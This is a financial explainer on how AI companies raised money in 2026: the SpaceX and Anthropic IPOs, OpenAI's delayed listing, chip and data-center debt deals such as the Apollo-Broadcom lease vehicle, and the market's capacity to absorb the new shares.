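The underwriters charged a low percentage fee. SpaceX expected to receive $74.4 billion of the $75 billion after fees and expenses, or $85.7 billion if the banks used their over-allotment option. The $85.7 billion that SpaceX later reported as gross proceeds was therefore almost certainly the amount after fees, which would explain why S&P Global's figure is higher.

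### What was SpaceX worth?

SpaceX had about 13.1 billion shares after the sale, which made it worth $1.77 trillion at $135 each, or $1.78 trillion with the over-allotment shares. Fortune (2026) ranked it the seventh-largest US company on that basis.

About $176 billion of that value comes from 1.3 billion restricted shares, which Musk can vote but will keep only if SpaceX meets certain conditions. For 1 billion of them, SpaceX must reach a series of market values and establish a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. For the other 302 million, it must reach market-value targets and build data centers outside Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year.

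Without these shares, SpaceX was worth about $1.59 trillion at the IPO price. Renaissance Capital also left them out but valued the company at about $1.7 trillion. Its figure was "fully diluted", so it probably included shares that employees could receive later through options and stock awards. Adding the options and awards listed in the prospectus raises the $1.59 trillion to $1.68 trillion.

At any of these values, buyers were paying mostly for future profits. SpaceX calculated that each $135 share came with only $8.87 of net assets, and most of that was cash the new shareholders had just put in. Before the IPO, net assets were $3.32 a share.

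Buyers also got little say in how SpaceX would use their money. They bought Class A shares, which have one vote each, while Class B shares have ten. The IPO shares make up 4.9% of the company but carry about 1% of the votes. Musk had about 82% of the votes, according to Fortune (2026).

### How much of the SpaceX IPO was for AI?

SpaceX became partly an AI company in February 2026, when it bought Musk's company xAI with its own shares. Its AI segment includes data centers, the Grok models and the social network X.

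SpaceX's AI segment accounted for a small part of the company's sales but most of its investment. The segment's 2025 revenue was $3.2 billion, or 17% of the company's $18.7 billion, according to Quartr's *Space Exploration Technologies (SPCX) Registration filing summary*. That includes revenue from X, so AI products and computing brought in even less. The Starlink satellite-internet business brought in most of the rest and was profitable, but the AI segment's $6.4 billion operating loss exceeded Starlink's profit.

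| | AI segment | Whole company | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $3.2bn | $18.7bn | 17% |
| Capital expenditure, 2025 | $12.7bn | $20.7bn | 61% |
| Capital expenditure, January to March 2026 | $7.7bn | $10.1bn | 76% |

In its prospectus, SpaceX listed AI computing first among its uses for the IPO money, followed by rockets and launch sites, satellites and general purposes, but it didn't say how much each would get. If it spends the $85.7 billion in the same proportions as its capital expenditure, between $53 billion and $65 billion will go to AI.

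That is only a rough guide, because SpaceX can change its plans at any time and some of the money it spends on its Starship rocket could also count as AI spending. SpaceX hopes to begin launching satellites that carry AI chips as early as 2028, and it says these will make economic sense at scale only if Starship becomes fully reusable.

SpaceX had said it might use part of its IPO proceeds to refinance a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that covers a company until it finds longer-term funding. On June 23 it instead sold $25 billion of bonds and planned to repay the loan in full, according to SpaceX's *Investor Updates* (2026). The bonds run for five to 30 years at interest rates of 5.35% to 6.65%, and cost SpaceX about $1.46 billion a year in interest.

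In the first quarter of 2026, before the IPO, SpaceX's operations brought in $1 billion in cash, while it spent $10.1 billion on equipment and buildings. At that pace, the IPO money would cover the gap for a little over two years. But SpaceX's capital spending had more than doubled in a year, so the money could run out sooner unless revenue also grows quickly.

### When could SpaceX's insiders sell?

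When a company goes public, its existing shareholders usually can't sell for the first 180 days. This lock-up period protects new buyers from a sudden flood of shares, since employees and early investors often own far more than the company sells in the IPO. At SpaceX, only about 4.3% of the shares could trade at first, according to NDTV.

SpaceX chose a staggered lock-up, which BNN Bloomberg (2026) described before the IPO. Insiders could sell some shares after the first results, more on five set dates, and another large block after the next results. They could have sold an extra 10% in August if the share price had been at least 30% above the IPO price, but it was too low.

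By December 8, most insiders will be able to sell all their remaining shares. Carter (2026), in *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date*, put that final release at up to 797.6 million shares, worth around $105 billion. If the extra shares had become available in August, only 328.4 million would have been left for December. These two numbers are 17% and 7% of about 4.69 billion shares, as the published schedule implies. The table uses that total to estimate the size of the other releases.

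| Release | Part of the 4.69bn shares | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| After second-quarter results, early August | 20% | 940 million |
| Five dates, late August to late October | 7% each | 330 million each |
| After third-quarter results, October 22 | 28% | 1.3 billion |
| December 8 | 17% | 798 million |

Another 7.8 billion shares, including all of Musk's, stay locked up into 2027. Musk has to wait 366 days from the IPO, and then he can sell everything at once. People who bought through the reserved 5% program had no lock-up, so they could sell on the first day.

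The December release will increase the number of tradable shares from 639 million in June to about 5.3 billion. Many insiders may choose to keep their shares. But the low supply in June probably made prices in the first weeks of trading a poor guide to the whole company's value.

### How SpaceX's share price gave up its gains

SpaceX's shares opened at $150 on June 12 and traded as high as $226 within days. Their highest close was $211.39, on June 16. By early July they were down to about $162, and on July 15 they fell below the IPO price for the first time, to $134, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026).

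The price recovered for a while but fell by about 9% on October 22, when insiders could first sell the block of 1.3 billion shares. SpaceX had just reported its first profitable quarter since listing, so the results probably didn't cause the drop. By October 30 the shares were at $134.72, just below the IPO price, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Closed October Below IPO Price After 8.7% Five-Session Drop* (2026).

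SpaceX shares closed at $132.01 on December 4, according to Carter's figures. This is 2% below the IPO price and 38% below the June peak. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026) gave a price of $127.44 a week earlier, so Carter's figure looks plausible.

SpaceX's IPO price looked too low in June. If the company had sold its shares at the first day's closing price, it would have raised about $16 billion more. By December, however, the shares were trading slightly below the IPO price. People who bought during the first week's rally lost far more than those who bought in the IPO.

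### How Anthropic raised $117.6 billion in November

Anthropic disclosed on June 1 that it was preparing an IPO, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). It had filed confidentially, which means it sent a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) without publishing it. The SEC can then ask for changes before competitors and the public see the company's accounts. The company can still decide not to list, and if it does so before publishing the prospectus, its accounts stay private.

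Unlike SpaceX, Anthropic used a price range, $70 to $78 a share. On November 18 it set the final price at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to ABC15 Arizona's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The $5 above the top of the range added almost $5 billion to the main sale of 980 million shares.

Anthropic's shares rose by as much as 34% on November 19, their first day of trading, and closed at just over $97, up 17%, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Major US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day because investors were worried about the outlook for AI, so strong demand for Anthropic didn't depend on a rising market. Anthropic had also just reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, though much of it came from a one-off charge.

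News reports put the IPO at about $81 billion, which leaves out the over-allotment option. The underwriters used that option in full and bought another 147 million shares. Anthropic (2026) gave the final amounts when it completed the sale on November 20:

| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares sold to the public | 1,103 million | $91.6bn | Anthropic |
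| Existing shares sold to the public | 24 million | $2.0bn | Existing shareholders |
| Private placement | 313 million | $26.0bn | Anthropic |
| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5bn | |

Anthropic raised $117.6 billion before fees. The public part, $93.5 billion, was larger than SpaceX's IPO, which had held the record for five months.

Seven companies bought the shares in the private placement. Five are in the chip business: AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The other two, Google and Microsoft, provide Anthropic with computing. All seven paid $83 a share, the same as the public, but received a separate class of unregistered shares that they can't freely resell.

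Anthropic's seven buyers can earn money both if its shares rise and when it spends on chips and computing. Berkshire Hathaway, by contrast, was simply an investor when it bought Alphabet shares in June. The seven may therefore have been willing to pay a price that an ordinary investor would have refused. But other investors were paying more than $83 a share a day later, and by the first day's close the seven had a combined paper gain of about $4.4 billion.

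By the same measure, Anthropic sold its public shares almost $16 billion too cheaply, a similar amount to SpaceX. But neither company could necessarily have raised that much more, because a first-day price reflects only what the keenest buyers will pay for the shares available that day. A higher IPO price might also have deterred some investors from placing large orders. SpaceX's first-day gain also disappeared quickly.

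Investors in Anthropic's private round did well, as the company's valuation rose 55% in less than six months, from $965 billion to $1.5 trillion. Some of that increase may be the $117.6 billion in cash that Anthropic had just raised. If the $1.5 trillion includes that cash, the existing business rose in value by about 43%.

SpaceX and Anthropic each sold only a small stake. At $83 a share, Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value implies about 18 billion shares, so the public bought about 6% of the company and the seven technology companies bought just under 2%. Only 2% of the shares in Anthropic's public offering came from existing shareholders, and none of the shares in SpaceX's IPO did. If Anthropic's insiders had sold a lot of their own shares, investors might have worried about what those insiders knew.

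### OpenAI moved its listing to 2027

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO about a week after Anthropic, AP reported on June 8 (*OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, ABC News, 2026). It hired Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which also led the SpaceX and Anthropic IPOs (Dina, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*, 2026). At the time, OpenAI seemed likely to list in 2026.

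By August, OpenAI's plan for going public had changed. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic had by then overtaken OpenAI in revenue, and OpenAI's losses were growing, so it may have been a bad time to ask investors to compare the two.

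In November that option seemed to be gone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a conference on November 4 that he expected the company to be ready for an IPO in 2027, but this did not commit it to a date (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). In early December OpenAI was still private. It had filed confidentially but had not announced a price or timetable.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the week of Anthropic's IPO that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Anthropic's first day of trading supports his claim, but SpaceX's shares were near or below their IPO price at the time. Altman also has an interest in investors believing this.

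OpenAI could wait to go public if its investors had paid on schedule, because they would have given it $87 billion by October. Those installments have now ended. Only Amazon's $35 billion is still to come from the March round, and OpenAI can collect it by going public before the end of 2028.

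## How did riskier companies borrow for data centers and chips?

A lender to Amazon can count on Amazon's whole business for repayment. A riskier company usually has to borrow against specific assets, such as a data center with a tenant or chips with a customer. Its lender mainly has to judge what the assets would sell for and whether the customer will keep paying.

By mid-October 2026, data-center developers and AI cloud companies had sold $37 billion of high-yield bonds for US data centers that year, more than four times the total for 2025, according to MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026), which summarizes a Forbes article. 华尔街见闻, citing The Information, put the year's high-yield bonds at about $55 billion. The higher figure probably includes all AI-related bonds. Neither figure includes private loans or leases, and a single private deal for Anthropic's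 chips in June was almost as large as the $37 billion total.

### Borrowing against a building, chips or a lease

| | High-yield bonds of a developer | Loan secured on chips | Leasing through a special purpose vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who borrows | A data-center developer or its project company | An AI cloud company | A separate company that owns only the equipment |
| What the money buys | Buildings, power and cooling | Chips and servers | Usually chips and servers |
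| What repays the debt | Rent from the tenant | Payments from the cloud company's customers | Lease payments from the user |
| Main dangers for lenders | Late construction, a tenant that fails, no new loan when the bonds fall due | A customer that leaves, chips that lose value quickly | A user that stops paying, chips that lose value quickly |
| Who loses first | The developer's owners | The cloud company's shareholders | The vehicle's owners, then its junior lenders |

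A developer usually finds a tenant first and then sells bonds to pay for construction. In September, for example, a group including an affiliate of the investment firm Blue Owl sold $1.1 billion of five-year bonds to expand the Digital Drive campus near Richmond, Virginia, 华尔街见闻 reported. CoreWeave has leased all 76 megawatts of computing capacity in the new facility. It will pay $2.94 billion over 15 years, an average of $196 million a year. The bonds yield 9.25%, so the developers owe about $100 million a year in interest.

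The rent comfortably covers the interest, but it won't be enough to repay the bonds when they fall due in September 2031. The facility should open in 2027 and 2028. If the developers collect full rent from the start of 2028, they will have received about $735 million by the due date. Five years of interest will take about $500 million of that, leaving $235 million before any running costs, or about a fifth of what they owe. They will almost certainly have to borrow again to repay the bonds, and new lenders will want to know whether CoreWeave can pay the rent for the remaining 11 years.

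A loan secured on chips has to be repaid faster than one secured on buildings because chips lose value faster. Suppose an AI cloud company buys $1 billion of chips, borrowing $800 million at 8% for four years. A customer will pay it $300 million a year for those four years, and running the chips costs $50 million a year. That leaves $250 million a year, just enough to cover equal annual loan payments of $242 million.

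If the customer goes bankrupt after two years, the company still owes $431 million. The lenders can take the chips, but they get all their money back only if the chips sell for at least 43% of their original price or another customer rents them on similar terms. Some lenders can also claim the company's other assets, though that helps less if the company has borrowed against those too.

In a leasing deal, investors set up a special purpose vehicle that raises money, buys the chips and rents them to the company that uses them. That company avoids a huge upfront payment, and the investors own equipment they can sell if the rent stops. Because the vehicle has no other business, its lenders often also want a guarantee from a financially stronger company.

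Meta gave such a promise for its Hyperion data center in Louisiana, guaranteeing part of the building's future value. Investors then treated the project's bonds much like Meta's own, according to Communications Today's *Apollo wraps up $35B debt to buy AI chips for Anthropic*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The June deal in the report applied the same idea to chips.

### The $35 billion financing of Anthropic's chips

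Anthropic wanted more than a gigawatt of additional computing, but it had lost $42 billion in 2025 and could not have borrowed cheaply on its own. On June 9, Apollo (2026) announced that it and Blackstone, both large investment firms, would provide $35 billion to finance the equipment. Apollo's structured-finance unit, Atlas SP Partners, set up a special purpose vehicle to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google develops with the chip designer Broadcom.

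The vehicle raised money in four layers:

| Layer | Amount | Interest | Does Broadcom cover a shortfall? | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 senior notes | $6bn | 1 percentage point above Treasuries | Yes | Banks |
| A2 senior notes | $24bn | 5.75% | Yes | Institutions, including Apollo's insurer Athene |
| B junior notes | $4.5bn | 8.5% | No | Not disclosed |
| Equity | $0.8bn | None fixed | No | Atlas SP Partners |

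Debt makes up $34.5 billion of the $35.3 billion package. Atlas put in just 2.3% of the money, so a small loss on the chips would wipe out its investment. Broadcom's promise is the main reason the vehicle could borrow with so little of its owner's money at risk, which most companies couldn't do.

Broadcom calls this promise "residual value support". If Anthropic misses its lease payments for long enough, the vehicle can sell the chips to repay its lenders. If the proceeds don't cover the senior notes, Broadcom pays the difference. The senior investors are therefore lending mainly against Broadcom's credit, and the notes received private ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range.

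The B notes lack Broadcom's support and pay 8.5% interest, 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 notes. If the A2 notes had also paid 8.5%, the vehicle would have owed another $660 million a year. Broadcom's support saves less than that, because the senior A2 notes would have been safer than the junior B notes even without it.

Broadcom confirmed the basic arrangement in its quarterly filing. On June 8, it found an investor partner to take over agreements to buy AI racks and lease them to a customer. Broadcom guaranteed the customer's lease payments over five-year terms, with a maximum exposure of $29 billion. It didn't name Anthropic or list the layers of debt in the filing, so those details come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, whose account Quartz (2026) repeated.

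Broadcom's maximum exposure is slightly less than the $30 billion of senior notes. That exposure grows as the racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays, so Anthropic will probably have paid for some of the early racks before the last ones are running.

Press reports differ on the price of the junior notes. Bloomberg's sources said investors paid full face value. The Financial Times reported 98 to 99 cents on the dollar, according to 李, in *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户*. At that discount, the vehicle would receive $45 million to $90 million less, which is little for a deal this large, but it would mean that even 8.5% wasn't quite enough to attract buyers for the unprotected part.

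Google and Apollo are each involved in the deal in more than one way. Google owns about 14% of Anthropic and helps develop the chips, as 华尔街见闻 pointed out. Apollo led the financing, its unit owns the vehicle, and its insurer bought some of the notes. Other investors bought roughly half of the debt, so companies with another interest in the deal didn't set the terms alone.

### What if Anthropic stopped paying?

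Suppose Anthropic stops paying after two years, when its lease payments have reduced the senior notes from $30 billion to $20 billion and the vehicle still owes all $4.5 billion of the junior notes. These figures are illustrative because the repayment schedule isn't public. The table shows who would get what, leaving out unpaid interest and the cost of selling the chips.

| The chips sell for | Senior lenders get from the sale | Broadcom pays them | Junior lenders get | The owner gets |
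|---|---|---|---|---|
| $26bn | $20bn | $0 | $4.5bn | $1.5bn |
| $22bn | $20bn | $0 | $2bn | $0 |
| $12bn | $12bn | $8bn | $0 | $0 |

If the chips sell for $22 billion, the sale doesn't cover the total debt. The junior lenders lose $2.5 billion, after collecting about $765 million in interest, and Broadcom pays nothing. If the chips sell for $12 billion, the junior lenders lose everything, and Broadcom has to pay $8 billion that the senior lenders would otherwise lose.

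In this example, Broadcom has to pay if the two-year-old chips sell for less than 57% of the vehicle's original funding. That could easily happen, because newer chips will be on the market by then and only companies whose software runs on TPUs would want these. Anthropic would also be most likely to stop paying when demand for AI computing is weak and few others need the chips. Google might buy them, but it could offer a low price, knowing that the seller had little choice.

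According to its filing, Broadcom can take over the lease itself instead of accepting a cheap sale. That would give it time to find another user, but it would have to keep paying the rent while it looked.

Broadcom accepts these risks because the financing helps it sell many more chips. It could probably absorb the loss. Its operations generated $10.5 billion in cash in the quarter to early May, and at that rate it would take less than nine months to cover the maximum exposure of $29 billion. But if Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would also lose a large customer, and its cash flow might drop just when it had to pay the lenders.

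The risk grows if Broadcom makes the same promise repeatedly. The $35 billion deal was the first on a platform intended to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic. At around $35 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost some $700 billion. Broadcom supported 85% of the June deal, but it couldn't support the same share of $700 billion without endangering its credit rating.

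### CoreWeave's recovery and its limits

CoreWeave depends more directly on lenders than Anthropic does, because it buys chips and rents data centers before its customers pay. In 2025, news of delays in building its data centers made its shares and bonds fall steeply. A delay postpones an AI cloud company's revenue and makes lenders doubt whether the company can meet its other deadlines.

By June 2026, investors had largely changed their minds. CoreWeave's shares had risen 43% since the start of the year, and the spreads on its bonds had dropped by around 4 percentage points, according to *Wall Street Is Rushing to Fund the AI Bonanza*. CoreWeave had raised more than $20 billion by then, about twice its annual revenue at the second quarter's rate.

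CoreWeave's landlords could also borrow more cheaply. The developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of high-yield bonds at 7% for a CoreWeave data center, compared with 10% in November 2025 (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). The lower rate saved Applied Digital about $48 million a year.

CoreWeave's second-quarter revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, to $2.575 billion, and its backlog reached $104 billion. At the second quarter's rate, CoreWeave would take about ten years to earn that much, so it has to build far more capacity to deliver what it has sold, and it needs outside money to do so. In mid-September it offered 35 million new shares and $3 billion of convertible bonds, and its shares fell more than 5%.

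A few days later, the Digital Drive bonds showed how much of the earlier improvement had been lost. They yielded 9.25%, 2.25 percentage points more than Applied Digital's bonds had in June. That comparison is imperfect because the deals had different developers and may have had different ratings, and Treasury yields had risen in the meantime. But the Digital Drive bonds also yielded about 2.7 points more than the average bond with the same BB− rating from S&P, a gap that rising interest rates can't explain because they affect all bonds. S&P said a key risk was the dependence on a single speculative-grade tenant.

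CoreWeave was much stronger in the autumn than at its low point in 2025, with a large order book and access to several markets, but investors still didn't see it as a safe borrower. Forbes suggested in October that AI cloud companies with heavy debts could end up like WeWork, which took long leases on offices, rented them out for short periods and went bankrupt when it couldn't fill them. How well the comparison fits depends on the customers. CoreWeave owes rent at Digital Drive for 15 years and will probably have to replace the chips there more than once in that time, so it needs customers who renew or new ones who pay as much.

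### Discounts became normal after July

The developers' bonds became harder to sell in the summer. According to Morgan Stanley's figures, all four high-yield data-center bond sales between July and about the end of September were at a discount, compared with three of the ten before them. Connor Minnaar, a portfolio manager at Manulife, said that at the start of the year investors had been much more willing to accept what developers offered.

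One of the four deals was for a data center leased to the trading firm Jane Street. The developer, Zenith Arc, sold the bonds in mid-August at 99.5 cents on the dollar. Their price then fell until they yielded more than older bonds with the same rating. Jane Street is known for spending heavily on AI computing and has invested in CoreWeave, so Campbell's *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours* treated the drop as a sign that even a well-known tenant wasn't enough to support the bonds' price.

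CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is building a data center for Meta, had to offer a larger discount. It sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, with a coupon of 7.875%. It therefore received $34.5 million less than it will have to repay, and it will also owe about $181 million in interest in the first year. If the bonds run for five years, the discount adds roughly 0.4 percentage points to the yearly cost. That alone wouldn't stop a project, but it means buyers wouldn't pay full price even with a coupon that high.

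CleanSpark also agreed to repay part of the debt in installments, which reduces the amount it must refinance when the debt matures. Investors wanted this protection even though Meta has an investment-grade rating, because Meta's ability to pay rent doesn't help if the developer can't finish the building, and CleanSpark's main experience was in mining bitcoin. A strong tenant still lowered the cost of borrowing, since the Digital Drive bonds sold at the same price with a higher yield.

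Several things had changed since the spring. Investors had already bought tens of billions of dollars of these bonds, and the hyperscalers were competing for much of the same money. Treasury yields had also risen, so investors could earn the same income with less risk. A banker described investors as moving "up" toward better ratings and better projects. By November, Oracle was offering up to 8.65% on investment-grade bonds, more than CleanSpark's coupon, although Oracle's bonds ran for up to 20 years.

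Higher interest mostly hurts the developers' owners, because they get what is left after lenders are paid. Suppose a data center costs $1 billion, the developer borrows $800 million, and the project earns 12% a year, or $120 million, before interest.

| Interest rate on the debt | Interest | Left for the owners | Return on their $200m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $56m | $64m | 32% |
| 9.25% | $74m | $46m | 23% |
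| 12% | $96m | $24m | 12% |

At 12%, the owners earn no more than the lenders but would lose their money first if something went wrong, so few would start a project on those terms. Most of the bonds sold by September paid well below that rate, but MATR's summary describes double-digit yields by mid-October, with the debt of riskier AI companies losing value. Some projects were therefore close to no longer being worth building.

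The high-yield market stayed open at least through the start of October, with no large deals withdrawn and no group of banks halting a loan sale because of weak prices. Minnaar called it a story about concessions "for now", since many companies cared more about opening data centers quickly than about the interest rate. Developers could still borrow, but by mid-October the low rates of June were gone, and borrowing costs were again at or above the 10% that Applied Digital had paid the previous November.

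### Oracle's notice in New Mexico made banks more careful

Banks were also lending enormous sums for data centers that Oracle would rent. The developer borrows the money, builds the data center and repays the banks from Oracle's rent, so the banks depend on Oracle almost as if it had borrowed the money itself.

| Project | Loan | Lead banks named |
|---|---|---|
| First site of Stargate, OpenAI and Oracle's data-center program | $7.1bn | Société Générale |
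| Two other Oracle sites | $38bn | JPMorgan and Mitsubishi UFJ |
| New Mexico | $18bn | Sumitomo Mitsui, among others |

Together these loans total $63 billion, more than the $35 billion of bonds that Oracle itself sold in 2026 through early November. Banks normally keep only part of such a loan and sell the rest to other lenders. If those lenders don't want it, the banks carry more risk than they planned and can lend less to the next project.

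In September, Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the developer of the New Mexico site, which is owned by Blue Owl, because the power supply was late. A force majeure clause excuses or postpones a company's contractual obligations when something outside its control prevents it from meeting them. Oracle hoped to use the clause to delay or avoid some of what it owed.

People familiar with the loan told The Information that it was well structured for the lenders and that Oracle would have to make its lease payments even if the site never got power. If they are right, Oracle bears most of the cost of the delay, because it would pay for a data center it couldn't use. If Oracle's reading prevailed, the developer might have no rent income to pay the banks. The contract isn't public, and the people defending it may have had an interest in selling the loan.

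The notice also affected other projects. One banker expected some banks to ask for stricter protection or reassess the risk of similar loans. Two people familiar with the matter said Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mitsubishi UFJ had all become choosier about data centers. All three helped lead the Oracle loans, so they may simply have had enough exposure to one tenant.

Banks were having trouble before the notice became public. On September 19, 华尔街见闻 reported that an $18 billion Oracle loan was selling slowly despite a discount, and the amount matches the New Mexico project. Other lenders had reason to hesitate even if the lease had no loopholes, because it is worth only as much as Oracle can pay, and Oracle was spending far more cash than it earned.

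### The largest deals still went ahead

Developers were paying more to borrow in the autumn, but Anthropic arranged a chip financing almost twice the size of June's. On October 26, the day Anthropic published its IPO filing, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley agreed to provide $63 billion, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report. A new special purpose vehicle will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027.

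Broadcom again promised to support the senior lenders, but senior debt made up about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total, compared with 85% in June. The part without Broadcom's support grew from $5.3 billion to $19.5 billion. Blackstone agreed to provide the committed portion of the second-lien debt, whose lenders can collect only after the senior lenders do.

| | June financing | October financing |
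|---|---|---|
| Total | $35.3bn | $63bn |
| Senior debt with Broadcom's support | $30bn | About $43.5bn |
| Everything else | $5.3bn | About $19.5bn |
| Part with Broadcom's support | 85% | 69% |

Investors were therefore willing to take more of the risk of Anthropic and its chips than in June. Anthropic was about to raise a lot of money from its IPO, which would make it a safer tenant. Broadcom may also have wanted to limit its exposure. The interest rates weren't disclosed, so the lenders who took more risk may have been paid well for it.

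If the new promise covers all of the senior debt, Broadcom could in theory owe up to about $72 billion on the two deals. That is more than the $66.7 billion Broadcom itself had borrowed by May. Moody's considered Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that its risk would rise if it supported several such deals in a short time.

In August, Nvidia took a different approach by making agreements with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to bring in more than $500 billion of outside capital for data centers, chips and factories, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia taps Wall Street for a half-trillion dollars* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the firms would "independently underwrite" the projects, meaning they would judge the risks themselves. This suggests they would rely less on a chipmaker's guarantee than Anthropic's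 lenders did, though they could still receive one.

The $500 billion is an aim for future projects, and the investment firms can presumably still turn down any that look too risky. It is therefore weaker evidence of the state of the market than Anthropic's $63 billion, for which the lenders had agreed to a specific purchase and tenant.

Both arrangements rely heavily on private credit, meaning loans that investment firms and insurers make directly instead of buying publicly traded bonds. Bank of America expected AI companies to raise about $685 billion in credit markets in 2027, 31% more than in 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026). The bank expected almost all of the roughly $160 billion increase to come from private credit.

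Private lenders can commit large amounts quickly and negotiate terms to fit one project, as Apollo did in June. But private loans are often unrated and rarely traded. When investors lost confidence in the Jane Street bonds, the price fell within weeks. If a private lender has similar doubts about a loan, outsiders may not find out until the borrower needs more money or misses a payment.

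## Could the stock market absorb so many new shares?

In early June some investors feared that companies would soon offer more AI shares than anyone wanted to buy. Listings by SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI could add almost $4 trillion of market value to US exchanges, according to *AI's mega stock deals raise specter of more shares than buyers* (Wittenstein and Ren, 2026). Alphabet was selling shares at the same time, and other large technology companies seemed likely to do the same. Ano Kuhanathan, head of corporate research at the credit insurer Allianz Trade, called the offerings "a huge supply event".

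Some of the companies now selling shares were buying them back until recently. A buyback reduces the number of shares in the market and gives cash to the sellers, who may then use it to buy other shares. Alphabet spent about $14 billion a quarter on buybacks in the first half of 2025, and Meta spent $3.16 billion in the third quarter of that year. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet bought back nothing and sold $12.4 billion of shares, a swing of nearly $27 billion a quarter from early 2025.

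Somebody has to own every share, so if companies offer more than investors want at the current price, the price falls until investors are willing to hold them all. How far prices fell when companies sold shares therefore indicates how easily the market absorbed them.

### Why $4 trillion of market value doesn't need $4 trillion of cash

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by all its shares, including those whose owners don't plan to sell. The float is the shares that can trade freely. At their IPO prices, SpaceX and Anthropic were together worth about $3.3 trillion, but the shares they offered to the public were worth only about $180 billion. OpenAI, the third company in the $4 trillion estimate, didn't list in 2026.

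But the float grows as lock-ups end. Goldman Sachs found that large companies listing with a float of less than 10% had an average float of about 46% a year later. For the three AI listings, it estimated that this would add roughly $1 trillion of shares to the market by 2027. At a combined valuation of $4 trillion, going from 5% to 46% would release about $1.6 trillion, so Goldman presumably assumed lower valuations or expected some of the companies to list later.

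SpaceX's shares are becoming free to trade faster than the average. About 40% will be tradable after the release on December 8, less than six months after the IPO. The 4.7 billion shares released since June were worth about $620 billion at the December 4 price, seven times what SpaceX raised. But insiders didn't have to sell these shares, so $620 billion is the most they could have tried to sell, and actual sales were probably much lower.

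### What a 2% increase in the share count costs

Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year and has 1 billion shares, so it earns $10 a share. It sells 20 million new shares at $250 each and raises $5 billion. Until the company earns a return on that money, the same profit is spread over 1.02 billion shares, and earnings per share fall by just under 2%, to $9.80.

To get earnings back to $10 a share, the company needs another $200 million of annual profit, which is an after-tax return of 4% a year on the $5 billion. The required return equals earnings per share divided by the sale price, so it is lower when investors value the company more highly.

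| Price of each new share | Raised from 20 million shares | Extra profit needed | Return needed on the new money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 | $2.5bn | $200m | 8% |
| $250 | $5bn | $200m | 4% |
| $500 | $10bn | $200m | 2% |

For the ordinary shares Alphabet sold in June, the return needed to restore earnings per share was about 2.4%, based on its third-quarter profit. Ten-year Treasury bonds yielded about 5% in the autumn, so an investment could meet that requirement and still earn less than government debt. Shareholders will want considerably more for bearing the risk of a data center. They also have to wait for the data center to open, while the new shares lower earnings per share from the day the company issues them.

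### Where could the buyers come from?

Index funds were the most predictable buyers. They hold the shares in a published index, such as the S&P 500, so they must buy a company's shares when it joins. Nasdaq and FTSE Russell changed their rules so that SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI could enter their main indexes sooner. Wittenstein and Ren expected this to create heavy demand.

But index funds don't receive new cash when an index changes. Suppose funds with $1 trillion track an index whose members have a combined float of $40 trillion, and a company with a float of $86 billion joins. The funds need to buy about $2.1 billion of its shares, and they pay by selling $2.1 billion of the other members. If the new company's float grows to $700 billion, their holding has to grow to about $17 billion, so they have to sell more of the other members. Rob Arnott, founder of the investment firm Research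 Affiliates, expected this "drip, drip pressure" to widen the valuation gap between the new companies and the old ones.

So index funds can help SpaceX without helping the market as a whole. SpaceX can't join the S&P 500, the index with the largest following, until at least June 2027, because on June 4 the index's provider refused to shorten its 12-month wait for newly listed companies or waive its profit requirement.

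Other buyers may also have had to sell something. Before the IPOs, most people couldn't buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, so they bought shares in companies linked to them. A basket of OpenAI-linked shares had risen 33% in 2026 by early June, compared with 7.9% for the S&P 500. Marvell, which designs chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, was up 210%. Nigel Green of the financial adviser DeVere Group expected investors to sell such substitutes once they could own OpenAI and Anthropic shares. Tesla shares were vulnerable too, because they had long been the only way for small investors to bet on Elon Musk.

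New money could come from individuals' savings, pension contributions and sovereign funds, which invest on behalf of governments. Nicholas Colas, co-founder of the research firm DataTrek, thought there was "plenty of capital available" for both the IPOs and the share sales by listed companies.

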